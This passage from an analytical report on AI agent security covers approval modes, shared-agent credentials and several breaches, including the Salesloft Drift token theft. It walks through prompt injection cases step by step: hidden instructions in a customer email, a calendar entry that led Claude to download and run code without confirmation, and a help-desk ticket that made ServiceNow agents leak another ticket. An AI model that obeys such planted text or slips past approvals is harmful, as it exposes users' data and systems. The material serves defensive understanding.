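| Needs approval | Asks the employee | Runs unless the automated check flags the action | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the employee | Asks the employee | Asks the employee |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

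In Auto, a tool set to "Needs approval" can run without a person approving it. "Always allow" also removes most of the automated checking. The exception for destructive tools again depends on the connector's own label.

Anthropic's documentation doesn't make clear how Auto treats the organisation's rule for tools that can write. The guidance for Team and Enterprise plans states that members approve these tools in each task, which suggests that the employee would still have a chance to stop an email. The general Cowork guide mentions only that the rule may stop "Always allow" preferences from applying. If Cowork then treats the tools as "Needs approval", Auto can run them after an automated check, and Claude might send the email without asking her. A company that depends on members' approval should test the rule in Auto or turn the mode off.

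Auto is available to members by default. In late November, Anthropic was also making it the starting mode on Team plans. New tasks on Enterprise plans still started in Manual, except in Cowork's side panel in Chrome. Members can switch modes during a task.

"Always ask" is clearer because it applies in every mode, although Anthropic was still introducing it in late November and some features didn't fully support it. The employee could choose it for sending mail. But it covers only the tool she selects. Anthropic warns that Claude may get the same information through another tool, even one in a different connector, without asking, so she would have to know which of her tools overlap.

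### A script and a connector in the same plugin

Administrators can limit which internet addresses Claude's code may contact. As of 27 November, these limits don't cover MCP connections, web search, web fetch (a tool that retrieves web pages) or Claude in Chrome, which lets Claude act in the user's browser. These exceptions matter most when a plugin combines code with a connector.

A hypothetical plugin for renewing contracts has a script that calculates discounts from a spreadsheet and a connector that sends mail. The company allows code to contact only company servers.

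1. The employee asks Claude to answer a customer's email about a renewal. The email contains a hidden instruction to include the discounts that other customers receive.
2. Claude runs the script on the spreadsheet. If the script tried to send the figures to an unknown address, the network limits would stop it.
3. The script returns the figures to Claude, as its developer intended.
4. Claude puts the figures into a reply and calls the mail connector. The connector reaches the mail service through Anthropic's cloud, and the network limits don't apply.

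The limits still prevent a malicious script from uploading the spreadsheet by itself, but they can't stop Claude from passing the script's output to a connector. To stop the email, the company has to rely on the automated check, a person's approval, a policy that blocks the mail tool, or Claude recognising the injection.

Replacing the mail connector with a local MCP server would leave the company with fewer controls, since neither the network limits nor the role permissions cover a local server. Web fetch is a limited gap because it opens only search results and addresses that the user has shared, which makes it harder for an attacker to direct it elsewhere. An Owner can also turn off web search and Claude in Chrome.

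New network limits apply only to new sessions, so tightening them during an incident doesn't affect tasks already running. Cowork can send records of tool calls, file access and approval decisions to a company's security systems. If the company set up this monitoring before the incident, it can use the records to reconstruct what happened.

Anthropic says it has trained its models and added classifiers to resist prompt injection, but describes the remaining risk in Cowork as "non-zero". It advises users to avoid giving Claude access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. With a sales plugin, following the first piece of advice means giving up much of what makes the connectors useful. Anthropic's Sales plugin can also work without connectors, from notes and spreadsheets that the employee supplies. This takes more of her time, but Claude then sees a stranger's email only if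 she pastes it in.

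## Shared agents and stored connections: acting with someone else's access

In the examples so far, the sales employee started the agent herself, and it mostly used accounts she had connected. Companies also want agents that a team can share or that run unattended overnight. Such an agent often needs a shared connection, so the access it uses may not belong to the person asking.

OpenAI calls its shared agents workspace agents. An employee builds one for a recurring task, and colleagues can then run it in ChatGPT or from a Slack channel. It can also start on a schedule or when another program calls it. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes templates for finance, sales and marketing, each with built-in skills and suggested tools. A template therefore serves much the same purpose as a bundle, and the builder still has to supply the access.

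### Which connection a workspace agent uses

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two kinds of account, and the builder chooses one for each app. With an "end-user account", each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves, which is delegated access. With an "agent-owned account", the agent uses a shared connection and nobody has to sign in during the run. Despite the name, an agent-owned account can be the builder's own. OpenAI recommends instead using a service account, which belongs to a task or program rather than a person, and giving it access only to what the agent needs.

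Builders have this choice only when people run the agent in ChatGPT. Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in, as OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains, so an agent in Slack has to use shared connections for all its apps. Other runs without a user present generally work the same way. A builder who tests an agent in ChatGPT with end-user accounts therefore has to switch to shared connections when adding it to a Slack channel, and the same question may then return different files. If the builder also sets the agent to respond to every message in the channel, people can use the shared connection without meaning to.

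Workspace agents are off by default in Enterprise workspaces. Once an administrator enables them, a separate role permission controls who can publish agents with agent-owned connections. Write actions require approval by default, though a builder can change this to "Never ask". OpenAI describes no such default for read actions, so a shared agent can probably search its builder's files without approval.

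Builders can also add constraints to some apps. In OpenAI's examples, one constraint lets an agent read only a specific Google document, and another lets it send email only to one domain. But constraints don't filter what an app returns. If a builder blocks searches for the word "confidential", a search for something else can still return an email containing that word. Limiting the agent to one document is therefore much safer than blocking certain search terms.

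### Amazon Quick and Copilot Studio

Amazon Quick, a business data and agent product from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses different credentials depending on how the work starts. According to AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick*, an action that a user requests runs with that user's credentials. An automated workflow uses a service-level credential and can reach everything that credential permits, regardless of who created the workflow. A person can approve the workflow's actions at run time only if the company has added a review step. AWS therefore tells companies to focus their review on when they approve the workflow.

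Quick can also answer from a knowledge base, a searchable collection of company documents. If the company created the knowledge base with support for document permissions, Quick checks those permissions on every search and returns nothing if it can't check them. Otherwise, Quick does not enforce permissions on individual documents, and the company can't add support for them later. A knowledge base without this support can have the same effect as a shared connection, even when every user has signed in separately.

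In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent, called its maker, can have a tool run with either the maker's own credentials or those of whoever uses the agent. Microsoft enables both options by default and warns that maker credentials can let users retrieve information or take actions that only the maker's account allows. Administrators can block maker credentials with a control that was due for general release on 25 August 2026, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced by Itelio. Blocking them switches every existing agent in the affected environment to end-user credentials at once, and scheduled agents then fail because no user is there to sign in.

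| How the agent starts | Whose access it uses |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT workspace agent, run in ChatGPT | The user's or a shared connection, as the builder chooses for each app |
| ChatGPT workspace agent, run from Slack | A shared connection |
| ChatGPT workspace agent, run on a schedule or by another program | Generally a shared connection |
| Amazon Quick, action requested by a user | The user's |
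| Amazon Quick, automated workflow | A service-level credential |
| Copilot Studio, end-user credentials | The user's |
| Copilot Studio, maker credentials | The maker's |

### A finance manager shares her agent

A finance manager wants to stop answering the same budget questions every month. She builds a workspace agent, connects it to SharePoint with her own account and tells it to help department heads with questions about their own departments. Then she shares it with twenty of them. None of them has permission to open the finance folder, which contains the department budgets, a salary plan and a draft list of next year's job cuts.

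The head of marketing asks how much of her travel budget is left. The agent finds the figure and tells her, which is what the manager built it to do.

The head of customer support asks whether his team will lose any posts next year. The question is about his own department, so it fits the agent's instructions. The agent searches the folder, finds the draft list and summarises the part about his team. He learns about the proposed cuts before the company has decided on them.

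A third department head asks the agent how much is spent on salaries in the cost centre he shares with one colleague. The agent answers £190,000. He earns £92,000, so he can work out that his colleague earns £98,000, although the agent never gave him anyone's individual salary.

SharePoint would approve all three searches because the manager is entitled to read these files. Only a sentence in the agent's instructions separates her access from theirs, and the second and third questions comply with it. Unless she adds a constraint, the agent can also search anything outside the finance folder that her account can open through the app. If she later joins a project to buy another company, the agent gains access to that project's files without anyone changing the agent's configuration.

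If she gives a colleague "Can edit" access to the agent, he can rewrite its instructions and publish a new version, and the agent may keep using her account. If she shares it with a group, new members of the group get access automatically. If the agent can send mail from her account, the approval request presumably goes to the person running it, so a department head running the agent could approve an email that goes out in her name.

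An investigator could easily start with SharePoint's records, which would normally attribute the searches to the manager's account and so show a finance manager reading finance documents. The ChatGPT compliance logs are more useful because they record runs, the agent's messages, requests to connectors and how the agent obtained its authorisation. The investigator would probably have to match the two sets of records by time to find out who learned about the cuts. The agent's analytics page wouldn't help, since it shows only the numbers of users and runs.

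Amazon Quick's logs have a similar gap. Its activity log records who did what, and its chat logs record questions and answers but not the text of the documents Quick retrieved. A company may therefore know what an agent told someone without being able to see what else the agent had read.

With delegated access, the department heads would connect their own SharePoint accounts. SharePoint would block all three from opening the files, including the one with the travel budget, and record who had tried. To make the agent useful again, the manager would have to put each department's figures somewhere its head could open them. This is more work, but it makes her decide who may see which figures before anyone asks.

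### When a shared connection is the better choice

Some work can't wait for a person to sign in. A report due at six in the morning needs a connection that works when no one is there, and a Slack agent that answers a whole department has to use a shared one. Companies that ban shared connections have to give up these uses or find another way to run them.

A shared connection can also have less access than any employee. In the finance example, the IT department could create a service account that can only read a folder of approved budget summaries. An agent using this account couldn't find the draft cuts, no matter how a department head phrased the question.

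The same limit helps against prompt injection, because an email from a stranger can't direct the agent to files that the service account can't open. Delegated access gives the manager no such protection for the salary plan, since she can open it herself. (ServiceNow agents can run with the rights of the user who invokes them, and the ServiceNow case later shows how this can go wrong.)

Everyone who can use the agent can potentially learn anything the service account can read, so the folder should contain only material that all of them are allowed to see. Each folder added later increases what they could learn. A service account with access to the whole finance site would expose about as much as the manager's own account, and to the same people.

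All of this assumes that requests come through the agent. But an agent that works while nobody is signed in needs stored credentials, and someone who steals a copy may be able to use them without the agent.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

This happened on a large scale in August 2025. Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Drift stored tokens for these connections, including refresh tokens, which an application uses to get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again.

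The break-in began months earlier, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which reports the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm it hired to investigate. Between March and June, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code. The attacker downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user, then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections.

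From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker used these tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, reproduces some of the queries. The attacker first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a system, then retrieved the records. In one query, the attacker requested up to 10,000 support cases.

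Larsen and colleagues conclude that the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After taking the data, the attacker searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are likely to contain these because customers sometimes paste them in when asking for help. A connection to one service could therefore lead the attacker to others that Drift had never been connected to.

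Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes the data loss at one affected customer, a security company. The data was mostly business contact details, internal sales account information and basic case data. The incident did not affect the company's products or services.

Google's threat intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed an impact, according to a later report by The Hacker News (2025). Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and others may have lost data without announcing it. Palo Alto Networks referred to "hundreds of organizations", which suggests the true number was well above 22.

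The attacker's stolen tokens came from sign-ins that customers had already completed, so Salesforce received requests that appeared to come from Drift. The tokens are enough to explain the breach, and Google found no vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform behind it. *Salesloft Drift AI Supply Chain Attack*, a notice from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, instead places the breach in a wave of attacks on vulnerabilities in Salesforce software.

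A request's origin could still show that it wasn't genuine. Salesloft told companies connected to Drift that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of internet addresses. Some of the attacker's requests came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates. A customer's Salesforce system would probably have rejected those requests if it had accepted Drift's token only from the listed addresses.

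### Cutting off stored access

On 20 August, Salesloft told Drift administrators that it had detected a security issue and asked them to reconnect to Salesforce. The notice did not mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft also told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the issue didn't affect them, which turned out to be wrong. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

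Several parties had to cut off different parts of Drift's access:

| Access | Who cut it off | When |
|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce | 20 August |
| Drift Email's tokens for Google Workspace | Google | By 28 August |
| Drift's connections to Salesforce, Slack and the marketing product Pardot | Salesforce | 28 August |
| All other Salesloft connections to Salesforce | Salesforce | 28 August |
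| Remaining affected OAuth tokens | Salesloft, by replacing the keys that identified Drift to other services | By early September |
| API keys that customers had given Drift | Each customer, in each connected service | From late August, on Salesloft's advice |

API keys took longer to deal with because customers had created and managed them themselves, so Salesloft couldn't cancel them centrally. Like a token, an API key lets one program use another. A customer with keys for five services had to find and cancel all five, and any key they overlooked could still work.

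Revoking the Salesforce tokens doesn't seem to have ended the intrusion. Mandiant's final summary, which Salesloft published, dates it from 22 March to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. The summary doesn't describe what the attacker did in the last two weeks of that period.

Cutting off a vendor's access can also disrupt customers' work. Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Disables All Integrations With Salesloft* quotes Salesforce's statement that customers could not connect through any Salesloft app "until further notice". The block included Salesloft's main sales platform, where Mandiant later found evidence only of limited reconnaissance. Salesloft's log of the interruption, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), dates the restoration to 7 September. Until then, sales activity didn't reach customers' records and managers couldn't get up-to-date forecasts. Martin's *Salesforce Re-Enables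 Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* reports that Salesforce left Drift disconnected even then.

Salesloft's own AI agents kept working during those ten days because they had copies of customer data from the last synchronisation. This was convenient for customers, but it also shows that revoking access stops new requests without deleting the data a vendor already has.

### An employee's grant to an AI tool

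The Drift customers had chosen to connect the product to their company systems. But in April 2026, an attacker reached Vercel, the web hosting company whose Claude plugin appeared earlier, through an AI tool that Vercel hadn't bought.

Vercel (2026) traces the incident to a break-in at Context.ai, which made a tool that a Vercel employee used. The attacker used that access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account and then their Vercel account, and from there got into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and which often include passwords or keys. None of the variables Vercel identified as exposed were ones that customers had marked "sensitive". Vercel described the affected customers as "a limited subset" and later found a small number of additional affected accounts.

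Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) explains how the two companies were connected. Context AI's consumer product let AI agents act in a user's other applications, and at least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context AI discovered a break-in in March, notified one customer and closed the product's cloud environment. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the attacker had probably also taken users' tokens. Closing the cloud environment would not by itself have cancelled any tokens already copied.

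The two accounts agree on the route, but Vercel stresses the compromise of the outside tool, while Context AI points out that Vercel's settings seem to have let an employee grant such broad access. The breach probably required both. If Vercel had required an administrator's consent for new applications, the administrator could have refused the grant, and Context AI would have had no Vercel Google Workspace token to lose.

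In the companies' published accounts, neither incident involved an agent choosing a harmful combination of tools. In the Drift case, the attacker used the stolen tokens to query Salesforce directly, without going through the chat agent, so a better defence against prompt injection or an approval card in the agent would not have helped. Narrower permissions would have. A website chat agent may need to look up a visitor's company, but it's hard to see why it would routinely need access to thousands of support cases.

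Deleting an AI tool after such a breach isn't enough, because the tokens and keys it held may still work in other services. Vercel similarly advises its customers to replace exposed credentials before deleting a project or account, because the old ones may still give access to production systems.

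## Claude Desktop Extensions: from a calendar entry to commands on a computer

The attackers in the Drift and Context AI cases used stolen tokens, but in February 2026 the browser security company LayerX described how an outsider might take over someone's computer without stealing anything first. Its researchers put a task in a Google Calendar entry and asked Claude to deal with the calendar, and Claude ran commands on the computer. The calendar connector and the program that ran the commands were separate products that didn't depend on each other, but Claude used them together.

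LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* classed this as remote code execution, which means that an outsider can run code of their choice on someone else's computer.

### Two separate parts

A Desktop Extension is a zip archive containing a local MCP server for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for Windows and Mac, and a manifest describing the server's tools and settings. Installing local servers used to require programming tools and hand-edited configuration files. With Anthropic's format, a user downloads the file, opens it and clicks "Install". The files originally ended in .dxt and now end in .mcpb, but much press coverage still calls the format DXT.

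Installing a Desktop Extension feels like adding an extension to a web browser. But LayerX points out that Desktop Extensions run outside any sandbox, unlike browser extensions, which the browser confines, and describes this as "full system privileges". Anthropic says the extensions' servers have access based on the user's permissions. On many company computers, those are narrower than an administrator's.

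The extension in LayerX's test was Desktop Commander. Anthropic's *Desktop Commander* directory page lists 24 tools, among them tools to read and edit files, start programs and stop them. Anyone who installs it is asking for an agent that can run commands. By itself it has no link to a mailbox or a calendar, so a stranger has no easy way to put text in front of it. (It isn't perfectly safe alone, since a file the user has downloaded can also contain instructions.)

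The calendar connector, by contrast, could bring in text that other people wrote. A hostile entry might have misled Claude about the day's meetings or caused it to move one, but the connector couldn't start a program.

LayerX first asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One calendar entry, titled like a task, contained plain instructions to download and run code. Claude read the entry through the calendar connector and used Desktop Commander to follow the instructions. By LayerX's account, Claude didn't ask for confirmation.

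Claude had to interpret "it". LayerX argues that a human assistant would have taken the request to mean resolving scheduling conflicts. Most users probably would mean that, although some keep a to-do list in their calendar and would want the tasks done. Claude had less reason to treat the entry as the user's own. LayerX used no hidden text or disguised wording, so a filter that looks for the usual signs of prompt injection might have flagged little.

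### The conditions, including one that LayerX leaves out

For the attack to work, several things had to be true at once:

- The user had installed both parts, and Claude could use them in the same conversation.
- Her request was broad enough for Claude to treat the contents of an entry as work to be done.
- The calendar contained text written by the attacker.
- The approvals in force let Claude run the commands without stopping to ask.

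LayerX doesn't explain how the entry would get into a victim's calendar. TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* describes a theoretical attack in which the attacker invites the victim to an event. This route is plausible, since the security firm Miggo had written a month earlier about using calendar invitations to extract private data through Google's Gemini, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*.

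The approvals are harder to reconstruct because LayerX doesn't state its settings. The researchers may have given Desktop Commander permanent approval before the test, or Claude Desktop may have run the commands without ever asking. A user who had kept the prompts on could have refused the command in the first case but would have had no warning in the second. Anthropic assumes the first case in its reply. LayerX's complaint that Claude never consulted the user sounds more like the second, but "no confirmation prompt" is true of both.

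LayerX also says the entry triggers the behaviour "reliably", but doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate. Its result is good evidence that Claude could make this connection, but much weaker evidence of how often Claude would have made it for an ordinary user.

### Exposure, severity and "zero-click"

LayerX claims that more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions were exposed, but it doesn't explain how it counted them and names no victim. The attack needs both a source of text written by outsiders and a program that can run commands, so someone with only one of the 50 extensions might not be exposed. A count of people who had both, with approvals loose enough for the attack to work, would be more useful and could be far below 10,000.

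OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the researchers' demonstration as an incident that "directly led to harm" to users' systems, but names no one whose system was harmed. A reader who counts entries in the monitor would therefore count the demonstration as an attack.

The severity score of 10 out of 10 also comes from LayerX. Roy Paz, its principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that he assigned the score himself, using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for security flaws (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*). Under version 3.0, a flaw that requires the user to take part can score at most 9.6, so a 10 means that Paz did not count the user's request to Claude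 as participation.

Geordie, another security vendor, scored the flaw at 7.7 under version 4.0 in its *Technical Advisory* (2026), because the attack has preconditions and the user plays a passive part in it, and rated the overall risk "Medium". Michael Bell, who runs the security company Suzu Labs, similarly said in Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Extensions Expose Over 10,000 Users To RCE Vulnerability* (2026) that the 10 "needs context" because the attack requires a specific combination of extensions. Geordie's score seems closer to what LayerX demonstrated, though the "Medium" rating should not reassure a company where many people have both parts installed.

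"Zero-click" has the same problem as the score. Security researchers normally use the term for attacks that succeed without the victim opening or clicking anything. The label fits LayerX's example in that the victim doesn't open the entry or follow a link. But the attack works only if she asks Claude to act on her calendar, and she may never do so, or may ask for something narrower.

Scheduled tasks would bring the attack closer to the literal meaning. On 25 February, about two weeks after the disclosure, Anthropic added recurring tasks to Cowork. If an employee scheduled a task to deal with her calendar every morning, and that task could use both parts, the attacker could rely on it every day without her having to repeat the request.

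### What a user accepts by installing a tool

LayerX reported the behaviour to Anthropic before publishing. Anthropic declined to change it, saying the behaviour "falls outside our current threat model". The company described Claude Desktop's use of local servers as a development tool that runs in the user's own environment, with servers the user has chosen and given permissions to.

CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026) contains the fullest version of Anthropic's position. Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez said the attack requires the user to have intentionally installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". In her account, the user's configuration and the computer's existing controls define the security boundary. She compared installing an MCP server to installing other third-party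 software, and added that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection.

This is a reasonable answer to one complaint. A person who installs a program with full command-line access should expect it to run commands, and Anthropic can't make such a program harmless without removing the reason to install it.

LayerX, though, argues that calendar data should never reach a program this powerful without the user's explicit and informed consent, "at minimum once". In Anthropic's view, a user who turned off the prompts had already consented. But she consented to the tool, and the setting came with no warning that a stranger's calendar entry might supply the command. She may also have turned off the prompts while working on her own files, before she connected a calendar.

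Anthropic's marketing also makes it harder to put the whole burden on the user. It launched the format to bring local servers to "non-technical users", who could install extensions from its directory without "vetting code", and it said that its team reviewed submissions for quality and security. Five weeks after the disclosure, Anthropic's *Getting Started with Local MCP Servers on Claude Desktop* (2026) still invited users to choose "Anthropic-reviewed tools". The warning on Desktop Commander's directory page is much more cautious. It tells users to trust only developers they know, because Anthropic can't verify that tools will work as intended or stay the same. A careful reader can reconcile these statements, because reviewing an extension doesn't mean approving every use of it, but the non-technical users Anthropic had in mind probably wouldn't make that distinction.

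Outside experts CSO Online consulted split along similar lines. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI vendor Oakie.ai, said that agents are meant to chain actions and that the remedy is for companies to control which extensions they deploy. Rock Lambros of the security firm RockCyber replied, in effect, that Anthropic had already built sandboxing for Claude Code and then shipped Desktop Extensions without it. Both have a point, but while a sandbox would have limited what the downloaded code could access, it wouldn't have stopped Claude from obeying the calendar entry.

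Paz told CSO Online that Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot ask for permission before they go beyond a user's explicit instruction. If so, Anthropic could have done the same, and it is a poor defence to say that agents simply work this way. The article gives only his summary of the comparison, without settings or results. His colleague Eyal Arazi noted that most rival agents work inside a browser, which shields the operating system. If a browser agent can't run local commands, the comparison doesn't show whether it would ask permission before running them.

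### Who could have prevented it

The publisher of the calendar connector could have marked entries from outside the user's organisation or left out their descriptions, which might have made Claude more careful. But the publisher could not have known that Claude also had access to a terminal, and hiding descriptions would have made the connector worse for everyone who hadn't given Claude that access.

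Desktop Commander's publisher could have made the program ask for confirmation before running any command. But the program received the command from Claude in the normal way, with nothing to show that it originated in a calendar entry. A list of forbidden commands would help only if Claude couldn't change it, and the extension includes a tool for changing its configuration.

An administrator had stronger options, although many individual users don't have one. From the launch of the format, companies could block particular extensions or publishers, or turn off the directory. Blocking Desktop Commander would have stopped this attack. But these controls work on one extension at a time, so an administrator who approves the calendar extension and later approves a command tool may never consider the two together.

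The user could have declined to install both, kept the prompts on or asked for something more specific, such as a list of tomorrow's clashes. Geordie advises against combining extensions that bring in outside data with ones that execute code. That's good advice, but to follow it she would have to do the analysis that neither publisher had done and give up a good deal of useful work.

That leaves Anthropic, whose application handled both calls. It could have warned the user when she added the second part. It could also have required a fresh approval for any command that Claude issued after reading a calendar, even if she had permanently approved the command tool. Developers would have found this irritating, because they often want an agent to read a bug report and then run code. Some users would also have clicked through the prompt, as most participants did in the Anthropic test described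 earlier. But Anthropic was the only one of the five that could have seen the whole sequence as it happened, so it seems fair to expect more of it than its reply offered.

Paz called for a "shared responsibility" model that would settle who secures which layer of an AI product. Such a model would be of limited use if it only divided up the layers, because the calendar connector and Desktop Commander could each have had a responsible owner without anyone being responsible for the connection between them.

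### Changes since February

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), up to 12 November, don't announce a fix for this case, but they do list related changes. The limits on individual connector tools became available on Enterprise plans on 28 May, but they don't apply to local servers such as Desktop Commander. The scanner that Anthropic introduced on 6 August checks uploaded skills and plugins for malicious content. It would have found little here because the malicious content was in the calendar.

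Anthropic has moved away from the format somewhat. A July copy of Anthropic's *Build a desktop extension with MCPB* calls it "the secondary distribution path" and recommends remote servers for the directory. In June, Anthropic (2026) also removed the option to install these extensions from local files, but it listed the change only under "3P", a heading that appears to cover companies running Claude Desktop through another provider, such as Amazon's cloud. Desktop Commander was still in the directory on 1 October. Plugins can also contain the same kind of program.

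Some approval rules are also stricter now, such as Cowork's "Always ask" setting, and Anthropic has replaced its models several times since the test, so a current model might well refuse the same entry. Akamai, which has since bought LayerX, republished the disclosure. An October copy of Paz's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* still describes the flaw as unfixed, but its text dates from February and isn't based on a new test. To find out whether the attack still works, a company that has both parts installed would have to run its own test, with a harmless command and the approval settings its employees use.

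## ServiceNow's ready-made agents: tasks passed from one agent to another

LayerX's attack joined a calendar connector to a command program from a different publisher. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described a similar failure between two ready-made agents, both from ServiceNow. When the first agent couldn't carry out an instruction it had read in a help-desk ticket, ServiceNow's software found a second agent that could, although no user had chosen to combine the two for the task.

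ServiceNow sells an online platform that companies use to run internal services such as IT help desks, where employees report problems as tickets. Its AI features are called Now Assist, though its newer documentation calls some of them Otto. About 8,400 businesses use the platform, according to SecurityBrief UK, but that figure doesn't show how many use its AI agents.

### A ticket reader and a record editor

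Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, published several agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One was "Categorize ITSM (IT service management) incident", which reads a ticket and assigns it a category. Another was "Record management", which could read, create and update tickets and related kinds of record.

The two agents belong to different ServiceNow products. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI in Now Assist for ITSM* lists the categorising agent in a ready-made workflow for sorting incidents, while the record agent is one of about 40 for ServiceNow's general platform. A reviewer would probably have approved either product on its own. The categorising agent reads text from anyone who can file a ticket, but can do little in response. The record agent can do much more, but it normally follows its user's instructions.

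ServiceNow's *Example AI agent* also presents the categorising agent as a model for customers who build their own agents. A customer who copies it will have another agent that reads text from people with fewer rights than the agent's user.

### How one agent finds another

ServiceNow calls the feature agent discovery. It lets agents help each other with a request even if nobody has placed them in a workflow together. By AppOmni's account, it depended on three conditions, and the default settings met all of them:

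- **A suitable model.** The language model had to support discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own Now LLM and Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- **A shared team.** Agents could only call on others in their team. ServiceNow automatically grouped agents published to the same assistant, "often without users realizing it".
- **Discoverability.** Other agents could only find an agent marked as discoverable, and ServiceNow applied that mark when a customer published the agent.

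Two components then run in the background. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and delegates tasks to them. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches the team's discoverable agents for the most suitable one. Nothing in AppOmni's description suggests that the Orchestrator checks who originally asked for the task.

In the demonstration, text in a ticket caused the record agent to be brought in. An administrator could easily misunderstand the setting and expect her own requests to do this. That would be a reasonable expectation, because ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* says a discoverable agent runs "when matched with a user's utterance".

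### How the information reached the wrong person

AppOmni calls the technique second-order prompt injection, because the attacker leaves text in a record and waits for someone else to have an agent read it. Costello created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. The demonstration then went as follows:

1. The low-privileged user files a ticket. Its description tells any agent reading it to copy in the description of another ticket first, with help from other agents if necessary. The user can't open that other ticket.
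2. The administrator asks the categorising agent to process the new ticket. She is entitled to read it, so the agent can read it too.
3. The agent takes the planted text as part of its task. The engine needs an agent that can change records, and the Orchestrator finds the record agent.
4. The record agent opens the other ticket and copies its description into the new one. The platform allows both operations because the agent is acting with the administrator's rights.
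5. The low-privileged user opens his own ticket, as he is entitled to do, and reads the copied description.

The access rules on each record worked as designed throughout. Even after the attack, the platform would still have blocked the user from opening the other ticket. But its text was now in a ticket he owned, and the original ticket's rule didn't cover the copy. To block the last step, ServiceNow would have had to record where the text came from and apply that rule to the copy.

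The administrator's agents had become confused deputies. Delegated access made this worse because the agents followed an instruction written by someone with few rights while using the access of the administrator, who had the most. If a support worker with narrower rights had asked for the same categorisation, the record agent could have opened only the tickets that worker could open.

Allowing only administrators to use the channel therefore gave no protection, because the attacker didn't need to start an agent and everyone who could start one had full rights. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* covers half of this problem, warning customers that the rules on who may start an agent don't determine what the agent can do afterwards.

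ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on during the tests and didn't stop the copying. The planted text read like an odd rule for handling the ticket. This may be hard for a filter to recognise as an attack, since help-desk tickets are mostly requests to do something.

### Further effects and the strength of the evidence

AppOmni says more complex planted text led an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. On a system that could send email, Costello could also send information out of the company. Both results would be much more serious than a copied ticket, but AppOmni describes them in far less detail.

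It isn't obvious how the record agent could have changed anyone's role. AppOmni's article says that it worked on tickets and other task records, and ServiceNow keeps user roles elsewhere. A later AppOmni article says the agent could create records in arbitrary tables, and that ServiceNow removed it after AppOmni reported a separate flaw in October 2025. If the agent already had that ability during the earlier tests, it could have made the change by itself. Otherwise the attack needed another agent. (The Hacker News (2026) reported that ServiceNow fixed the separate flaw on 30 October, with no evidence that anyone had exploited it.)

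AppOmni gives no success rate for any of these attacks and names no victim. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue hosted at MIT, classifies AppOmni's work as risk research, not as an incident. The Index also found no third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents.

AppOmni also has a commercial interest in the problem. It sells AgentGuard, which monitors ServiceNow agents for this kind of behaviour, and promotes it in the same article. Costello told The Hacker News that companies not closely examining their settings are "likely already at risk", which seems too broad. The attack needs a team that includes both an agent that reads other people's text and a powerful agent whose tools run without approval. AppOmni doesn't say whether the record agent's tools came configured that way or Costello changed them.

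These doubts are about how often the attack would work and how many companies were exposed. The mechanism is better established, because ServiceNow didn't dispute it.

### ServiceNow's position

ServiceNow's security staff told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings more clearly. Costello partly agrees, describing the finding as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" and not a bug in the AI.

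There is a good case for discovery. An administrator who publishes several agents to one assistant probably wants it to use whichever ones a request needs. Without discovery, she would have to pick an agent for each step or build a workflow in advance, and a request nobody had planned for would fail.

The hand-off between agents was intended, but presumably nobody at ServiceNow intended a low-privileged user to read someone else's ticket. ServiceNow also has a weaker defence than Anthropic had over Desktop Extensions, where the user had chosen both programs. ServiceNow supplied both agents, put them in a team and made them discoverable. The customer did publish them, but a customer who publishes two agents to the same assistant has not clearly decided to let one direct the other.

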